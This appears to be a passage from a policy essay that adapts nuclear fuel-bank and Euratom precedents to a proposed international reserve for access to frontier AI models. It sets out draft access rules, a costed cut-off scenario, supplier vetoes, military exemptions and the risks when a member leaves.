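But the company decides who qualifies, and its own government can overrule it. A hospital laboratory in another country has no right to the restricted version even if it meets every reasonable condition. The arrangement also binds only one developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) points out that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards each developer puts in place. A careless competitor with an equally capable model could undo the benefit of Anthropic's checks.

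A common body could leave the first decision to the company and hear appeals under published rules, as the Commission does for the Supply Agency. It could also require all developers of covered models to check their customers to the same standard.

### Rules for an access reserve

A fuel bank can store low-enriched uranium for decades, but a reserve of AI models would become outdated much faster. Anthropic, for example, released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. The reserve would need computers to run the models and regular new versions from developers. Countries would use the models over a network without receiving the weights.

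| Question | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| When does it open? | A supplier has cut off a country for reasons other than unpaid bills or misuse, and no comparable model is for sale on reasonable terms |
| Who is eligible? | Countries that admit inspectors to their large data centres and have no proven misuse of a covered model |
| What do they get? | Network access for essential services, with restricted abilities only for organisations that pass a check |
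| What does it cost? | The price before the cut-off, plus a share of the cost of updating the reserve |
| Who hosts it? | Data centres in three countries that are unlikely to join the same embargo |
| Who decides? | The head of the common body within 48 hours, with a review by an independent panel after 30 days |
| Must a country give up developing its own models? | No |

Unlike the IAEA bank's rule on open safeguards problems, the eligibility rule would not exclude a country because of an accusation alone. The drawback is that a country could keep using the reserve for some weeks while the panel investigated it, although the common body could suspend individual users at once.

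The last rule copies the fuel banks' concession on enrichment, since many governments would reject a demand to give up their own frontier models.

### One country loses its supplier

Suppose a country of ten million people relies on one American company for AI in its hospitals, electricity grid and government offices, and the US government orders the company to stop serving foreigners. A reactor operator whose fuel supply was cut off might still have a year's fuel in the reactor, but these users would lose their AI service immediately.

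The country has to try other sellers before drawing on the reserve. The real cut-off of June 2026 affected two models from one company, so many users could presumably have switched to a competitor, and the reserve would probably have stayed closed. The reserve would be needed if the order covered all American companies.

The government applies the next morning, and the head of the common body approves access for 100,000 essential workers within two days. The reserve needs a copy of the company's list of verified organisations so that the national cyberdefence team does not have to prove its identity again during the crisis. Hospitals and grid operators then spend about a week connecting and testing their software. This step is like making fuel assemblies, because software built around one model may behave differently with another. Users who had already tested a second model would finish sooner,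 as would a VVER operator with a licensed second fuel.

Companies charge for AI by the token, a fragment of a word. Suppose each worker sends the model 500,000 tokens a day, mostly documents, and gets back 50,000. At the prices of Fable 5.2, which are $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received, the daily cost is:

(50,000 million tokens × $8) + (5,000 million tokens × $40) = $600,000

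Ninety days would cost $54 million, about as much as a year's fuel for a large reactor from the IAEA bank at 2010 prices. A country of this size should be able to afford that. Keeping enough chips free for an emergency would be harder, because unused chips lose value every month. The reserve could rent them out on condition that it can take them back within hours.

The reserve would also make confinement harder. Storing LEU at a guarded site adds little weapons risk, but every site with a copy of a dangerous model is another place someone could steal it from. So the common body might keep the restricted version at only one site and the safeguarded version at all three. Both versions may use the same weights, so this would help only if the safeguarded version ran on a separate model without the dangerous abilities. Countries with the greatest need for advanced cyberdefence would then have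 the weakest guarantee.

### A supplier's veto

The reserve fails completely if the US government can also order it to stop serving the country. The US would probably attach conditions to American model weights, as it does to American uranium. The order would then apply to the reserve's copy, wherever the servers were and whoever owned the weights.

The 1996 agreement with Euratom suggests a solution. The United States could consent in advance to the reserve's use of the weights and retain the power to suspend that consent only for a few listed reasons, such as proven misuse. But Europe needed 18 years to get such terms even with its own enrichment plants, and most countries that would want an AI reserve have no frontier developer. The United States would also be giving up control in the kind of crisis when it would most want to use it.

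Attaching a supplier's conditions to later models would be harder still. Governments can divide obligations on mixed uranium by weight, but nobody can measure what share of a new model is American. Conditions attached to chips could reach even further, because a rule like the one for American reactors in the 1996 agreement would give the US government a say over any model that a foreign company trained on American hardware.

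Without advance consent, the reserve would have to use models from developers outside the supplier's control. These models might be less capable, but they would still be available.

### A military exemption

The United States and China would be unlikely to join a scheme that covered their military AI, and France's conduct in 1957 suggests that they would make an exemption a condition of joining. That exemption would do more damage than Euratom's, because civil accounts show when plutonium has left for a weapons plant but would not change if a defence ministry copied a civil model's weights.

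The exemption should therefore depend on places rather than purposes. Governments would list their exempt data centres and report how many chips they moved there, without revealing what the chips were used for. Inspectors would see if the military share of computing power grew, even if they couldn't see the models. This would also give some warning if a country used its civil access to free its own chips for military work, as imported uranium can free domestic uranium for bombs. Governments might refuse to report even this, because the number of chips would give rivals an idea of their military capacity.

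### A member leaves

A member that only uses the models over a network has no weights to keep when it leaves. The common body can end its access the same day, which gives it more control than Euratom had over Britain's plutonium. The threat of losing access could also discourage a member from leaving.

A host country is different, because the servers are on its territory. It could send in the police and expel the foreign staff, much as Iran could have done with a shared enrichment plant on its soil. The common body could encrypt the stored weights and keep the keys in other countries. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a host that prepared secretly might copy them while it was running. Only countries that already have models of similar capability would be fairly safe hosts, since they would gain least from stealing the weights. Those countries are also most likely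 to be suppliers.

Engineers from any member would also take home what they had learned. After three more years of improvements in methods, that knowledge and a few hundred chips might be enough to rebuild the model. The members could agree that their secrecy and inspection duties continue after a member leaves, as Urenco's founders did in the Treaty of Almelo. Enforcing those duties would depend on what the departing country still needed from the others.

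### What carries over

| Nuclear mechanism | Result for dangerous AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors with a legal right of entry | Carries over | Large developers have known sites and staff |
| Published access rules and a neutral decision-maker | Carries over | Countries can check in advance whether they qualify |
| A second supplier approved before a crisis | Carries over | Users can switch faster if they have tested another model |
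| Common ownership | Carries over with changes | Title helps in a bankruptcy or sale, but short licences and guarded servers do more |
| Material accounting | Carries over with changes | Compute accounts can find large developers, but testers must judge the models |
| Fuel reserve | Carries over with changes | It must provide a service, update its models and keep chips available |
| Advance consent from suppliers | Carries over with changes | The reserve depends on it, but buyers have less bargaining power than Euratom had |
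| Military exemption | Carries over with changes | It must cover listed sites, because copied weights leave no gap in the accounts |
| A fixed quantity that triggers control | Does not carry over | The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling |
| Recovering stolen property | Does not carry over | Nobody can be sure that every copy is gone |
| Dividing suppliers' conditions by weight | Does not carry over | A model derived from others has no measurable national shares |
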